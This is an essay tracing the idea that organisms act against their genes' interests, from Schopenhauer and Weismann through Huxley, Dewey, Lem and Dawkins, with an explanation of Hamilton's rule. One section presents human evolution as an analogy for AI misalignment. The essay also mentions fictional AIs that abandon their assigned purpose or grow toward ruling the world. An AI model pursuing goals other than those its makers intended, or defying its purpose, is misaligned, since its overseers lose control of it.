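# Organisms against their genes: the idea of rebellion in biology and philosophy before AI risk writing

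## Genes, organisms and how their interests can differ

Natural selection favoured sexual desire because, for nearly all of the human past, people who felt it tended to have children. The contraceptive pill prevents pregnancy but leaves the desire unchanged, so a couple can satisfy it without having children. Nothing has gone wrong in the couple, and they may feel no conflict because they had the sex they wanted.

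Biologists and philosophers have drawn a general idea from cases like this one. They hold that genes build an organism and set up its behaviour in advance but cannot control it from moment to moment, and that an organism able to reflect on its situation, as humans are, can act against the effects for which selection favoured its genes. Versions of the idea go back to the nineteenth century. Its best-known statement is in *The Selfish Gene* (1976), by the Oxford zoologist Richard Dawkins, and psychologists and philosophers were still working out the details in the early 2000s. To explain what it would mean for a person to act against her genes, one first needs to explain in what sense genes can gain or lose anything.

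### Selection among genes

Many genes exist in several variants. Suppose one variant gives a rabbit slightly sharper hearing, which helps rabbits escape foxes and leave more young. A larger share of the next generation then carries that variant, and if the advantage lasts, nearly every rabbit may eventually carry it. By then the rabbit that first had it is long dead. Its complete set of genes is gone too, because each parent passes on only half of its genes and the halves combine anew in every generation. Only the variant remains, as a line of copies. Dawkins (2015), in *This Is My Vision of "Life"*, recalls that the American biologist George C. Williams used Socrates to make this point. Nobody knows how many children Socrates had, but whatever he passed on to later generations was in the form of genes.

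Dawkins calls anything that is copied, and whose copies persist or die out, a *replicator*. On Earth, replicators are in practice DNA. Genes build the body, which he calls a *vehicle* or survival machine. Biologists have long argued over whether the gene or the organism is the "unit of selection", and Dawkins answers that both are, in different senses. Replicators are units of selection in the sense that they become more or less numerous. A vehicle leaves no copy of itself, but its replicators reach its offspring through its running, eating and mating.

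On this view, the genes in an ordinary body work together as well as they do because they all reach the next generation by the same route. A mammal's genes can be passed on only in sperm or eggs, so whatever helps one of them generally helps the rest. A virus in the same body can leave in a sneeze, and it may spread well even while it kills its host. Some of the body's own genes are also exceptions. Variants called segregation distorters get into more than the expected half of a carrier's sperm or eggs, and they can persist in a population even though they make their carriers less fertile.

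When biologists say that a behaviour is in a gene's *interests*, they mean that the gene would have more copies in later generations if the behaviour occurred than if it did not. A gene can have interests in this sense without wanting anything. Dawkins recommends imagining oneself as the gene to work out what its interests are, and adds that nobody really believes genes think about what to do. The anthropologist Donald Symons complained in 1979 that this device credits genes with a selfishness that only sentient beings can have, while it reduces the sentient beings to machines. His complaint is relevant to the idea of rebelling against genes, because a rebel normally has somebody to rebel against, and here there is only a number of copies.

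Some biologists also reject the emphasis on genes. The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould held that selection acts on whole bodies, among other things, and that changes in gene numbers only record the result. In his view, calling the gene the unit of selection confuses bookkeeping with causes. Whoever is right, biologists can still count the copies of a gene, and that count does not always match how well the animal fares.

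### Hamilton's rule

In *The Genetical Evolution of Social Behaviour. I* (1964), the British biologist W. D. Hamilton began by observing that, with very few exceptions, existing mathematical models of natural selection did not allow for traits that on average harm the individuals who have them. The models could account for parents who wear themselves out for their young, because a child has an even chance of carrying any given gene of its parent, so a gene that causes parental care tends to benefit its own copies. Hamilton noticed that the same reasoning applies to other relatives, such as full siblings, who are as closely related as parent and child.

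He measured closeness by the coefficient of relationship, *r*, which is the expected fraction of a relative's genes that are identical by descent with one's own, meaning that both people inherited them from a common ancestor. A person has two genes at each place on most chromosomes. For full siblings, the chance that both genes match by descent is 1/4, that exactly one does is 1/2, and that neither does is 1/4. A double match counts in full and a single match counts half, so *r* = 1/4 + (1/2 × 1/2) = 1/2. The value is 1/4 for half-siblings, 1/8 for first cousins, and roughly zero for strangers.

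Now take an act that costs the actor *c* units of reproduction (one can think of them as children) and gives a relative *b* units. Hamilton charged both amounts to the actor and then split the relative's gain. A fraction r of it goes to genes that the two share by descent. The remaining 1 − r goes to other genes, in the proportions in which the population already has them, so it affects how fast the population's genetic make-up changes and has no effect on the direction. The balance rb − c settles the direction. A gene that causes the act spreads when

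**rb > c**

Hamilton himself wrote the condition as a ratio of gain to loss that must exceed 1/r. Biologists now call the shorter form Hamilton's rule.

If the relative is a full sibling (r = 1/2), and the act gives the sibling three extra children but leaves the actor with one fewer, then rb = 1/2 × 3 = 1.5. This is more than 1, so the gene spreads. Counting copies directly gives the same result, at least while the gene is rare. The child the actor gives up would have had a 1/2 chance of carrying the gene, so the loss is half a copy on average. The sibling has a 1/2 chance of carrying the gene and, if so, a 1/2 chance of passing it to each child, so three extra children add an average of 3 × 1/4 = 0.75 of a copy. The act therefore produces a net gain of a quarter of a copy, even though the actor has one child fewer. If the relative were a half-sibling, rb would be only 0.75, and the same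 act would reduce the number of copies.

In Hamilton's model, nobody gives up his life to save a single person, but everyone does so to save three brothers, five half-brothers or nine first cousins (saving two brothers would only break even). The model also predicts that siblings will rob one another whenever the thief can use at least half of what he takes. Hamilton limited these predictions to organisms whose genes strictly fix their behaviour. Most of the later argument is about whether humans are such organisms.

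*The Genetical Evolution of Social Behaviour. II* (Hamilton, 1964) discusses a study of moths that the zoologist Blest had published the year before. A moth that has finished breeding can't add to its own offspring, but it can still affect its neighbours, some of whom may be relatives. In a camouflaged species, every surviving moth endangers the others, because a predator that finds one learns what to look for. In a species with warning colours, an old moth is useful, since it may teach the predator to leave that pattern alone. Blest found that, as expected, the camouflaged moths died sooner after breeding than those with warning colours. Their behaviour could even be read as wrecking their own camouflage and burning up their last reserves in random flight. Hamilton thought this selection was generally weak, but the example shows that a gene can leave more copies when its bearer dies sooner.

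Hamilton called the quantity that selection tends to raise in his model *inclusive fitness*. It is the number of offspring an individual has, excluding the effects of help or harm from others, plus the individual's effects on the reproduction of others, each multiplied by r. He proved that the population's average inclusive fitness always rises when individuals only confer benefits. Where they can also harm one another, he could show only that each generation changes in the direction of a higher average, and the change may overshoot. The model also assumes slow selection and a single bout of breeding, though he argued in the sequel that the outline of the theory did not depend on there being a single bout. Dawkins has since come to doubt that inclusive fitness is worth using, because it is hard to calculate. He told Hamilton that it would be better to drop it and reason directly from the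 gene, though he granted that both methods give the same answer when the calculations are done correctly.

Neither method measures how the animal feels. A gene's success, an organism's survival and an organism's happiness are different things, and selection affects survival and happiness only to the extent that they change how many copies of the gene are passed on. The three usually go together. Starved and injured animals breed poorly, so selection has favoured the capacity to feel hunger and pain, and an animal that avoids both is mostly doing what spreads its genes.

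The contraception case differs from the sibling case, in which the generous sibling has fewer children but the gene gains copies. The couple on the pill get what they want, and their genes are usually copied less. Hamilton's rule alone does not explain how this could happen. The explanation also needs the idea of a *proxy*, something an organism seeks because it once went along with reproductive success, as sex did, and the idea of a change from the *ancestral environment*, the conditions in which selection favoured the trait. A desire for sex served reproduction about as well as a desire for children would have, until contraception broke the reliable link between sex and children.

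### Three claims about genes and behaviour

Authors who write that people can rebel against their genes often run together three different claims.

Genes cannot control behaviour in real time. They influence it mainly by directing the production of proteins and so building a nervous system, which is slow. A rabbit that hears a fox has to respond within a second, using the nervous system it already has. Dawkins compared genes to programmers who cannot intervene once the program is running.

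A further claim is that organisms do not aim to copy their genes. A rabbit seeks clover and avoids foxes, and we need not suppose that it keeps count of its genes. Hamilton's wording is compatible with this. In his model each organism "appears to be attempting to maximize its inclusive fitness", and it can appear to do so without actually attempting it.

The boldest claim is that people may knowingly act against the copying of their genes. Such a person understands roughly why she has some desire and how acting on it would benefit her genes, and decides not to act on it.

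Any of these could be true without the next. Genes might have no control in real time and still build an animal that consciously wanted to spread them and worked out how. A moth, as far as anyone can tell, has no aim of copying its genes, but it isn't defying them either. A woman who takes the pill to finish a degree, and who has never heard of a gene, is evidence that humans desire things other than gene copying, but not that they knowingly defy their genes. Knowing defiance requires someone who understands the theory and acts against gene copying anyway, and even then a sceptic can reply that one evolved desire has merely outweighed another.

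### The comparison with AI and the evidence for the idea

*Misalignment* is an AI system's pursuit of goals other than those its makers intended. Writers on the subject cite human evolution as an apparent precedent. Over a very long time, selection favoured whatever increased gene copies, yet it produced a species that wants other things and has found ways to get them without passing on its genes. These writers argue that developers who train a system to score well on some measure may likewise end up with a system that seeks something else.

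The strength of that comparison depends on the support for its biological claims, which is very uneven. Historical texts can establish who held the idea and how early, but not whether it is true. Analogies such as the one with programmers make a claim easier to grasp, and thought experiments about machines built to serve someone else can show that a thing made for one purpose could coherently have purposes of its own. Neither can show that any real animal does. Evolutionary theory gets closer, since biologists can use it to work out what sorts of mind selection would tend to produce, from assumptions they can check.

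Birth records come closest to a direct test of whether human behaviour now works against gene copying. Falling birth rates suggest that it does, but parents of a few well-provided children might in principle have more descendants in the long run, and only records that span generations can rule this out. Birth records also provide little evidence about motives. To defy their genes knowingly, people would have to use deliberate reasoning to block an automatic response and replace it with another. Laboratory experiments can test whether this happens, but they typically last minutes and involve puzzles rather than decisions about family. Two questions need philosophical argument because no measurement will answer them: whether a person who uses other evolved desires to resist one of them has acted against her genes at all, and whether she has any reason to act against them.

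## Earlier versions of the idea, from Schopenhauer to Lem

The idea that an organism spends its life serving something other than itself is older than both genetics and Darwin's theory. From the 1840s onwards, writers variously proposed that the organism serves the species, the egg, a hereditary substance in the reproductive cells, or the genetic code. They disagreed even more about what people should do once they knew this.

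### Lovers as dupes of the species

In *Metaphysics of Love* (1844), the German philosopher Arthur Schopenhauer began by observing that poets write mostly about sexual love. He thought that a passion for which people ruin themselves, and sometimes die, must concern something important. He concluded that it concerns the next generation, because the choice of partners determines which people will exist. This matters a great deal to the species, but lovers rarely have it in mind.

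Schopenhauer argued that people exert themselves only for what they take to be their own good, so nature has to delude them into serving the species. A man becomes convinced that one particular woman will make him happier than any other could, when her real merit is that the two of them would have a well-formed child. Schopenhauer thought that people prefer partners whose departures from the human norm offset their own, so short men tend to want tall women. He compared the lover's fussiness to that of an insect that will lay its eggs only in one kind of flower or larva, whatever the effort or danger. Once the lovers have what they wanted, the delusion ends and they are no happier than before.

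This is close to the modern form of deception by reward, because the individual pursues a pleasure and in doing so serves an end he doesn't share. The individual and the species also have separate interests, since a man may wreck his career for a match that benefits only the child. But Schopenhauer described no process that could have produced the delusion. He wrote fifteen years before *On the Origin of Species*, and he attributed the lover's instinct to the *will*, his name for a blind striving that he took to be the inner nature of everything. He also treated the species as the beneficiary, whereas a gene can spread without benefiting the species.

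In Schopenhauer's account of the delusion, lovers pursue pleasure and always produce a child for the species. The account doesn't allow for a couple who use the pill to enjoy sex without conceiving.

He wouldn't have called that couple rebels in any case. In his view desire itself is the problem, because each want leads to another and having children passes the suffering on. He ended the essay by calling lovers traitors, because they secretly prolong a misery that would otherwise soon end. His remedy, which he set out elsewhere in *The World as Will and Representation*, is denial of the will. A person who understands that the same will suffers in every creature stops willing, and voluntary chastity is the first step. Schopenhauer accepted that universal chastity would end the human race. This is a kind of knowing defiance, since it depends on seeing through the delusion, but it leaves the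 person with no desires to pursue instead.

### The egg and the germ-plasm

In *Life and Habit* (1878), the English novelist Samuel Butler wrote that "a hen is only an egg's way of making another egg," which he said people had often remarked. He wondered why people say that the hen lays the egg rather than that the egg lays the hen. He blamed human conceit, since a hen is more like us, and added that the egg does not cackle when it has laid the hen.

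The joke drops the assumption that the adult is the point of the life cycle. Butler used it to support a theory that heredity is unconscious memory. He thought a chick grows a beak because it in some sense remembers growing one before, in the bodies of the ancestors with which it is continuous. By 1885 he was trying to connect this memory with vibrations in the body's substance. On this theory, hen and egg are stages of one very long life, so they can't have opposed interests and the hen has nothing to rebel against. Butler thought people had little reason to complain of the arrangement.

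His aphorism lasted longer than his theory. The American biologist Edward O. Wilson quoted it in *Sociobiology* (1975) and updated it to say that the organism is only DNA's way of making more DNA. The quotation documents the influence, though Wilson borrowed only the phrase.

Butler came closer to describing a conflict of interests when he wrote about machines. *Past Visions of Artificial Futures* traces his thinking from a newspaper letter of 1863 to the novel *Erewhon* (1872), in which he compared machines, which need people to reproduce, to flowers that need bees. The argument is that people help machines breed better because they believe it is in their own interest, but the machines have preyed on a human preference for material over spiritual goods, and the human body may become rudimentary. People are thus the machines' carriers, and the reward they work for harms them. The Erewhonians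 respond by destroying most of their machines. In *Life and Habit*, Butler did not suggest that the egg exploits its carrier in this way.

The German biologist August Weismann gave the priority of the egg a basis in biology. *Essays upon Heredity and Kindred Biological Problems* (1889) collects his main papers, which date from 1881 onwards, for English readers. He proposed that the egg contains a special hereditary substance, the *germ-plasm*. A developing animal uses part of it to build the body and reserves the rest, unchanged, for its own eggs or sperm. The germ-plasm thus continues from generation to generation, and each body is a side branch that dies. Russell (1930) quotes Weismann as saying that every generation develops into an identical product because it has an identical starting point.

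Weismann held that nothing that happens to the body alters what it passes on. He cut the tails off mice for five generations, and none of their 901 young had a shortened tail. The result counts against the inheritance of injuries, but it does not test the inheritance of effort and habit, which mattered more to followers of Lamarck. Butler went on defending Lamarck's side in *Essays on Life, Art and Science*.

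In the 1881 paper, on the length of life, Weismann also argued that natural selection had shortened lives. He reasoned that a worn-out animal takes the place of a sound one, so its death benefits the species. As in Blest's moths, what is good for the individual differs from what selection favours, although Hamilton explained the moths by effects on relatives and Weismann appealed to the good of the species. Weismann was explaining heredity and death, and he described no deceptive reward and proposed no response. Dawkins later wrote in *The Selfish Gene* that the doctrine of the germ-plasm had foreshadowed his central idea.

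In *On Narcissism*, Freud (1914) used the idea of the germ-plasm in one of his arguments for distinguishing the sexual instincts from the "ego-instincts" of self-preservation. An individual, he wrote, leads a double existence. He has his own purposes, but he is also a link in a chain that he serves against his will, or at any rate without willing it. The individual regards sex as one of his own ends. From another point of view, he is an appendage to his germ-plasm and puts his energies at its disposal "in return for a bonus of pleasure". Freud compared him to the heir to an entailed estate, who may occupy it for life but cannot stop it from passing to the next in line.

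Freud repeats Schopenhauer's bargain, with Weismann's germ-plasm in place of the species. Freud's individual doesn't know that he is also working for the germ-plasm, but unlike Schopenhauer's, he does not overestimate the pleasure. Freud recommended no response to this arrangement. He also gave the passage less weight than later readers might. He admitted that the hypothesis of two kinds of instinct rested "scarcely at all" on psychology and mainly on biology, so the passage is not evidence from his patients that people serve their germ-plasm. He was prepared to drop the hypothesis if psychoanalytic work produced a better one.

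In the standard English translation, Freud calls the individual the "mortal vehicle" of a possibly immortal substance, which sounds much like Dawkins. But the translators chose "vehicle" for Freud's *Träger*, which means a bearer or carrier. Similarities in wording like this are poor evidence of influence. The link to Weismann is much firmer. James Strachey, the translation's editor, points to it in a note, and Freud discussed Weismann at length in *Beyond the Pleasure Principle* (1920). Schopenhauer's influence is harder to establish. Freud acknowledged how much they agreed, but said in 1925 that he had read Schopenhauer very late in life.

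### Combating the cosmic process

The British biologist Thomas Henry Huxley, who had spent decades defending Darwin in public, gave his lecture *Evolution and Ethics* in Oxford in May 1893. He used the term "cosmic process" for the endless change and struggle of the natural world, including natural selection. He held that humans had succeeded in this struggle through cunning, ruthlessness and a readiness to seize whatever they could, qualities they share with the ape and the tiger. In his view, these qualities became defects once people lived in organised societies. Civilised people would gladly be rid of these impulses but still have them, so they call them sins and punish the resulting acts, in extreme cases with "axe and rope".

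Some of Huxley's contemporaries thought that society should let the struggle for existence run its course, since it had served living things so well. He replied that "fittest" means only best suited to the conditions. If the northern hemisphere cooled enough, the fittest plants might be lichens and microscopic algae. He also argued that evolution can't show that kindness is better than cruelty, because both evolved, and the thief follows nature as much as the philanthropist does. He concluded that ethical progress depends on "combating" the cosmic process, and that people should try to make as many as possible fit to survive.

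Much of the lecture is about people who tried to escape the process instead. In Huxley's telling, the ascetics of ancient India hoped to extinguish desire and so cease being "the instruments of the evolutionary process", and the Stoics wanted desire to no longer move the will. Schopenhauer's remedy was more or less the same, and he admired the Indian versions of it. Huxley called such escapes flight from the battlefield, and remarked that none of the modern pessimists he could think of had taken up a beggar's life.

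He himself relied on law, custom, education and science. Human intelligence had turned the wolf's brother into a sheepdog, so he thought it ought to be able to do something about savage instincts in people. He didn't expect to overcome those instincts completely, because a few centuries of civilisation could hardly undo millions of years of severe training.

Huxley's 1893 publication makes a more complete case for rebellion than any earlier text, but its target is a process and the impulses that the process left behind. His ape and tiger are vices that people recognise and struggle with. Anything with interests separate from the organism's appears only in an endnote, where Huxley explained that one part of the growing germ becomes the body and perishes, while another part stays as it was and continues in the offspring. He compared the part that continues to the runner of a strawberry plant,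 which may live on indefinitely while it puts out plant after plant. The publication therefore contains both an undying germ line and a call to revolt, but Huxley never suggested that people should revolt against the germ line.

Huxley also overstated the conflict. He said that virtue is opposed "in all respects" to the conduct that succeeds in the struggle for existence, though he had observed earlier in the same lecture that wolves can hunt in packs only if they refrain from attacking one another. Hamilton's rule later gave another reason to doubt that the opposition is so complete. George Williams nevertheless revived Huxley's position in the 1980s, but he identified the enemy as selection among genes.

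### Dewey's reply

Critics soon objected that if evolution produced everything in human beings, it also produced the conscience with which they are supposed to fight it. In the same month as the lecture, The Spectator argued that evolution is as much at work in moral law as in the falcon's beak. According to Seth's *Man's Place in the Cosmos*, a reviewer in another journal thought Huxley had come close to St Paul's division between nature and grace.

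Huxley denied that he had separated ethics from the rest of nature. In a note to the lecture, he compared the ethical process to the governor of a steam engine, a device that the engine drives and that keeps it from running too fast. In the preface to *Evolution and Ethics, and Other Essays* (1894), he admitted that it seems paradoxical for ethical nature to be the enemy of the nature that gave birth to it, but insisted that the paradox is true. He added that people can't do without what they inherit from forefathers who were "puppets of the cosmic process". A society that gave up this inheritance would fall to outsiders, and one dominated by it would destroy itself.

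The American philosopher John Dewey (1898), in a reply also called *Evolution and Ethics*, took the objection furthest. He began with an illustration from a later essay of Huxley's, in which a gardener replaces the plants that grow naturally on a plot with others, and the weeds return if he stops working. Huxley saw this as human effort at war with nature. Dewey agreed that the garden needs continual work but denied that the gardener is at war with nature, because he supplies water, light and soil of kinds that occur naturally elsewhere, and so uses one part of nature to alter another.

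Huxley had said that the fittest are whoever suits the conditions. Dewey replied that human conditions now include laws, customs and other people's expectations, so the fittest under all these conditions are the ethically best. He imagined an early group considering whether to kill its sick and aged members to gain an advantage over its rivals. A wise leader advises against it, because looking after the helpless will teach the group to plan ahead and will bind its members together, so they will fight better.

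If fitness means reproduction, this part of the reply fails. A swindler may suffer all of society's penalties and still leave many children, and a conscientious celibate leaves none. The leader's argument is also about the group's survival, and a group can flourish while the genes of its most caring members become rarer within it.

Dewey was more convincing about the impulses themselves. He argued that the promptings of the ape and the tiger are the material of both sin and virtue, and that courage, patience and even self-sacrifice are trained forms of the same self-assertion. In his view, people struggle with their impulses because an act that once suited one set of conditions must now suit another. He thought Huxley's phrase "the fittest of former days" summed up the problem. This is very near the later idea that a trait can outlast the ancestral environment in which selection favoured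 it, and neither Schopenhauer nor Freud had anything like it. Dewey concluded that morality has no permanent enemy, since the best habits of the present might in millions of years be as much of an obstacle as the tiger's promptings are now.

Dewey also accused Huxley of contradicting himself by saying that the struggle for existence had largely ended within society and yet remained a powerful enemy there. But there is no contradiction, because by Dewey's own account impulses can survive the struggle that produced them, and Huxley wanted to curb these inherited impulses.

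Dewey saw human beings as an organ of the cosmic process, set apart mainly because the process has become conscious in them. Animals adapted by blind trial and error, whereas people can foresee and experiment. If he is right, nobody fights evolution from outside, but people can still act against the effects for which selection favoured a trait, just as a governor slows the engine it is part of. For example, foresight may have evolved because it helped people to raise children, but a woman can use it to plan a life without any.

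### A computer lectures on the genetic code

By the time the Polish novelist Stanisław Lem took up the subject, biologists had identified DNA as the hereditary substance and worked out how it encodes proteins. Lem's *Golem XIV* consists mainly of lectures by a fictional supercomputer. The first, on the human species, appeared in Polish in 1973. Lem added another, *Lecture XLIII* (Lem, 1981), in which the computer discusses itself, when *Golem XIV* came out as a separate book. Marc Heine's English translation of Lem's *Imaginary Magnitude* contains both lectures.

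The first of Golem's three laws of evolution is "The meaning of the transmitter is the transmission." An organism exists only to pass on the code. Selection does not favor progress, and any makeshift body will do if it lasts long enough to transmit. Golem calls organisms scaffolding and sums up their situation as "Pass the code on, and you will live a little longer." The organism gets survival in return, whereas Freud's individual got pleasure. Another law is that the thing constructed is less perfect than what constructs it, so the human body is less perfect than the code.

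The story makes the separation of interests very clear, and it contains two rebellions. Golem's makers designed it for military strategy, but it abandoned that work for philosophy. It also advises its listeners to "abandon the human being", which would mean giving up much of their inherited nature, including their feelings. Huxley wanted to restrain some impulses for the sake of other people, whereas Golem regards all human emotion and the morality of the Gospels as redundant.

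Lem said that he shared many of Golem's views on the accidental creation of humanity, though less emphatically, but not its contempt for feeling and for the Gospels. Lem.pl's *The Selfish Gene* (2015), an article on Lem's official website, quotes a 1972 letter in which he told his translator Michael Kandel that a computer could state things he would not otherwise dare to say.

The same article credits Lem with the theory of the selfish gene a few years before Dawkins. The first lecture predates Dawkins's book, but Hamilton's mathematics was older still, and Williams had argued for selection among genes in 1966. Golem also describes the code as a message that every organism must carry, but leaves out the rivalry between variants of a gene. Without that rivalry, a gene has no interests that could conflict with its carrier's. Lem.pl offers no evidence that Dawkins knew of the lecture, and the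 English translation did not appear until the 1980s.

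## Dawkins on genes as programmers who cannot intervene

Dawkins was teaching the idea well before Lem had a fictional computer lecture on it. Dawkins (1996), in *A Survival Machine*, recalls that Niko Tinbergen, who studied animal behaviour, asked him to teach a course at Oxford in 1966, when Hamilton's papers were still new. He taught his students to think of animals as machines that carry their instructions with them, and he wrote *The Selfish Gene* about ten years later. He claims credit for the rhetoric and for working out the theory's implications, but not for the theory itself.

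In the fourth chapter of *The Selfish Gene*, Dawkins takes up a question that earlier writers had mostly passed over. If an animal is a machine for spreading its genes, how can those genes, which are molecules inside its cells, control what it does, and how closely? He answers mainly with analogies. These can show that his account is coherent, but facts about genes are needed to show that it is true, and the chapter includes some of those too.

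Dawkins starts with machines that appear to have purposes, such as the governor of a steam engine, to which Huxley had compared ethics. The engine whirls two balls round on hinged arms. When it runs too fast, the balls fly outwards and the arms partly close the steam valve. When it slows down, the balls drop and the valve opens again, so the speed keeps returning to one value. Dawkins defines the "goal" of such a machine as the state it tends to return to. A guided missile works on similar principles and can look as if a pilot were flying it. Engineers designed it to hit its target, but nobody steers it on the way. Dawkins thinks people overlook this difference between designing and steering when they say that computers can't really play chess because they only do what a human operator tells them.

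### The chess programmer

A chess programmer can't choose the computer's moves during the game, because that would be cheating, so he has to give it instructions beforehand. He can't list the best move for every position, because he could never finish the list. The computer can't follow every line of play to the end either, because there are more possible games than atoms in the galaxy. He therefore writes rules that cover many positions at once. For example, a bishop's two coordinates must change by the same amount, though not necessarily in the same direction. He may also add general advice, such as not leaving the king unguarded.

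Dawkins held that genes control behaviour indirectly, as a programmer controls a computer. They set the animal up beforehand, and while it acts they "can only sit passively inside". The comparison also shows why their instructions have to be general, since there are too many possible situations to deal with one at a time.

When the book appeared, the best programs played like good amateurs. In 1997 IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. None of its programmers could have done that, so it is hard to argue that they were really the ones playing. But a chess programmer could still interfere by cheating. Dawkins wanted to show that genes could not interfere at all, so he turned to science fiction.

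### A computer from Andromeda

The obstacle is that protein production is slow. Building an embryo takes months, but a mouse that notices an owl overhead has a fraction of a second to react. Dawkins illustrated the problem with a novel by the astronomer Fred Hoyle and the television writer John Elliot, who based it on their own 1961 television serial, as Nicoll (2018) explains in *A For Andromeda*. In the story, a new British radio telescope picks up a coded message from a civilisation 200 light years away. The message contains the design for a computer and a program to run on it. Scientists build the computer, which then gives them instructions for creating a human being as its interface, according to Zweig in *Dani Zweig's Belated Reviews*. The computer is well on the way to ruling the world when the hero destroys it with an axe.

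Dawkins asked in what sense the Andromedans control what happens on Earth. News takes 200 years to reach them, so they can't know whether anyone has built the computer, and a request for guidance would take 400 years to answer. The original message therefore has to contain all their instructions. These have to suit any planet with advanced technology, because the Andromedans don't know who may be listening or in what conditions.

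Dawkins's summary leaves out the human being that the computer designs, although this part of the plot suits his argument rather well. The Andromedans could hardly have known what the inhabitants of Earth were like, so their program must have enabled the computer to find out. He also puts the telescope at Jodrell Bank, a real observatory, instead of the novel's fictional Bouldershaw Fell. In a note to the 1989 edition, he added that the sequel moves the aliens to the Andromeda galaxy, about two million light years away, and that readers could change the figure as they liked. These details don't affect the argument, which needs only a delay longer than the time in which the computer has to act.

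Genes meet that condition, though Dawkins exaggerated the gap by comparing a quick reaction with the building of a whole embryo. Nerve cells can switch some genes on within minutes of a stimulus, and animals need newly made proteins to form lasting memories, so genes remain active in the adult brain. But a protein that arrives half an hour later is still thousands of times too slow to save the mouse. Biologists can measure these speeds, so the time-lag argument doesn't depend on Hoyle and Elliot's story.

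When he retold the story in 1996, Dawkins described the message as "a program that anticipates all possible eventualities". In the earlier chapter he had said such a program was impossible, because life, like chess, has too many possible eventualities. The earlier version is better, because a program that covered them all would make learning unnecessary, and the rest of the chapter is about what animals do because no such program exists.

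### Predictions and rewards

Dawkins credited the zoologist J. Z. Young with the observation that genes have to do something like predicting the future. A polar bear's genes "predict" cold by giving it a thick coat, and snow by making the coat white. Such coats helped earlier bears survive, so the genes for them are still around. If the Arctic suddenly turned into a desert, a cub would still grow the same coat and would die because of it, along with its genes.

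A fixed trait such as a thick coat can't settle choices that change from day to day. An animal that goes to a water-hole risks meeting a predator, but it will eventually die of thirst if it stays away. It can go rarely and drink for a long time with its head down, or go often and take quick gulps. The safer policy depends on how the local predators hunt. Dawkins described every such decision as a gamble. Animals don't have to calculate the odds consciously, because selection favours brains whose choices turn out well on average, though a single choice may still kill an animal with a well-adapted brain.

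An animal can learn when its surroundings vary too much for fixed rules. Dawkins imagined the instructions for learning as two lists, one of rewards, such as sweet tastes, orgasm, mild temperatures and a smiling child, and one of things to avoid, such as pain, nausea, an empty stomach and a screaming child. The animal repeats whatever led to a reward and stops doing whatever led to something it should avoid. This takes far fewer rules than a catalogue of good foods and safe places would, and it can work in conditions that none of the animal's ancestors met.

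The lists still depend on predictions, for example that eating sugar and copulating will help genes survive. Dawkins pointed out that the predictions in his example did not cover saccharine, masturbation, or the dangers of eating too much sugar where it is unnaturally plentiful.

In each of these cases a proxy no longer tracks reproductive success, but for different reasons. Saccharin and masturbation provide the reward without the food or the mating that used to come with it. Sugar is real food, but a strong appetite for it can do harm now that it is plentiful, which it rarely was for people's ancestors. Learning probably makes substitutes like saccharin more of a problem, because people who know what they enjoy can set out to manufacture it, while an animal with fixed responses makes mistakes only about things it happens to come across.

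Experiments partly support the saccharine example. In 1950 Fred Sheffield and Thornton Roby reported that hungry rats would learn to work for saccharine, although it gave them no calories. But in 2008 Ivan de Araujo and colleagues found that mice that could not taste sweetness still learned to prefer sugar water to plain water, apparently because their bodies registered the calories. Sweetness is therefore rewarding in itself, but animals also have other signals that food is worth eating, so their lists of rewards are longer and more redundant than the one Dawkins made up.

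People who put saccharine in their tea, like the couple on the pill, get what they want without necessarily defying anything.

### Learning, simulation and a single instruction

Some chess programs of the time could also learn. They chose moves with a small random element, kept a record, and after each win gave slightly more weight to the tactics that had preceded it. The programmer still defined what counted as winning but no longer set the value of each tactic.

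Learning by trial and error takes time, and an error may be fatal. Dawkins thought that some animals reduce both the time and the danger by simulation, in which they model the relevant parts of a situation in their heads and try out each option there. He suggested that consciousness might arise when a brain's model of the world becomes so complete that it has to include the brain itself, though he called the evolution of consciousness the most profound mystery facing modern biology. He also allowed that computers might one day be conscious when they simulate. Hoskin writes in *Dawkins's leap of faith* that Dawkins now thinks the AI model Claude might be conscious.

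Dawkins saw this history as the gradual "emancipation" of survival machines from their genes. He compared genes to policy-makers and brains to executives, and said that brains had taken over more of the policy as they became better at learning and simulating. He said the trend's logical conclusion, which no species had reached, would be for the genes to give the animal a single instruction, to "do whatever you think best to keep us alive".

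An inherited instruction can leave out details only if the animal can supply them. A frog snaps at small moving objects, and it can starve among dead flies because they don't move. An instruction to eat anything nourishing would cover the dead flies, but a frog has no way to work out what is nourishing, so the crude rule serves it better. For an animal that can learn which plants are good to eat in its own valley, a detailed inherited list of foods would be a handicap, because it would exclude good local foods that its ancestors never met. So as brains improve, selection should tend to favour instructions that specify less about the means and more about the result.

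More general instructions do not necessarily make an animal more independent. An animal that followed Dawkins's single instruction could choose any methods it liked, but not its aim. It would eat sugar only when it judged that this helped its genes, and it would regard the contraceptive pill as a threat unless having fewer children now meant more descendants later. In one respect it would be the most obedient animal possible. Humans differ because much of what they plan for, even years ahead, resembles the items on the old list, such as pleasant food and the company of children, and they can pursue these at their genes' expense. Dawkins wrote in this chapter that brains even have the power to rebel, for instance by refusing to have as many children as they could. If so, they have that power because the trend he described toward more general instructions stopped before it reached the single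 instruction.

### Bees that open cells

Dawkins then conceded that comparisons with computers have limits, and turned to the inheritance of behaviour. He knew of no experiments on altruism, so he described one on honeybees by the American entomologist Walter Rothenbuhler.

A disease called foul brood kills bee grubs in their wax-capped cells. In some strains, called hygienic, the workers uncap the cells of infected grubs and throw the grubs out of the hive, which keeps the disease from spreading. Workers in other strains leave infected grubs where they are. When Rothenbuhler crossed the two kinds, none of the hybrid colonies removed infected grubs. He then crossed the hybrids with the hygienic strain. Some of the resulting colonies uncapped the cells and removed the grubs, some did neither, and others uncapped the cells but left the grubs inside.

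Rothenbuhler guessed that one gene affected uncapping and another affected removal. If so, some of the colonies that did nothing should be able to remove grubs but never get the chance because they don't open the cells. When he took the caps off himself, about half of the colonies that had done nothing threw out the grubs. Later researchers found that more than two genes contribute.

The experiment is better evidence that genes can influence a complicated action than any of the analogies are. It also illustrates what biologists mean by a gene "for" uncapping, which is a variant that makes the difference between bees that uncap cells and otherwise similar bees that don't. No gene could make a bee open a cell without thousands of other genes and a hive to live in. Such differences are enough for selection to act on, whether or not the genome contains anything like a program.

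### Where the comparison fails

The chess programmer, the Andromedans and the genes all set something up in advance and then leave it to run, but otherwise they have less in common than the chapter might suggest.

| | Chess programmer | Andromedans | Genes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle to intervening | Rules of the contest | 200-year delay each way | Slow protein production |
| Foresight | Can imagine new positions | Can reason about unknown planets | None |
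| Later correction | Can rewrite the program between games | None for at least 400 years | Variants that do badly become rarer |
| Effect of the machine's destruction | A lost game | None | Loss of the copies in that body |

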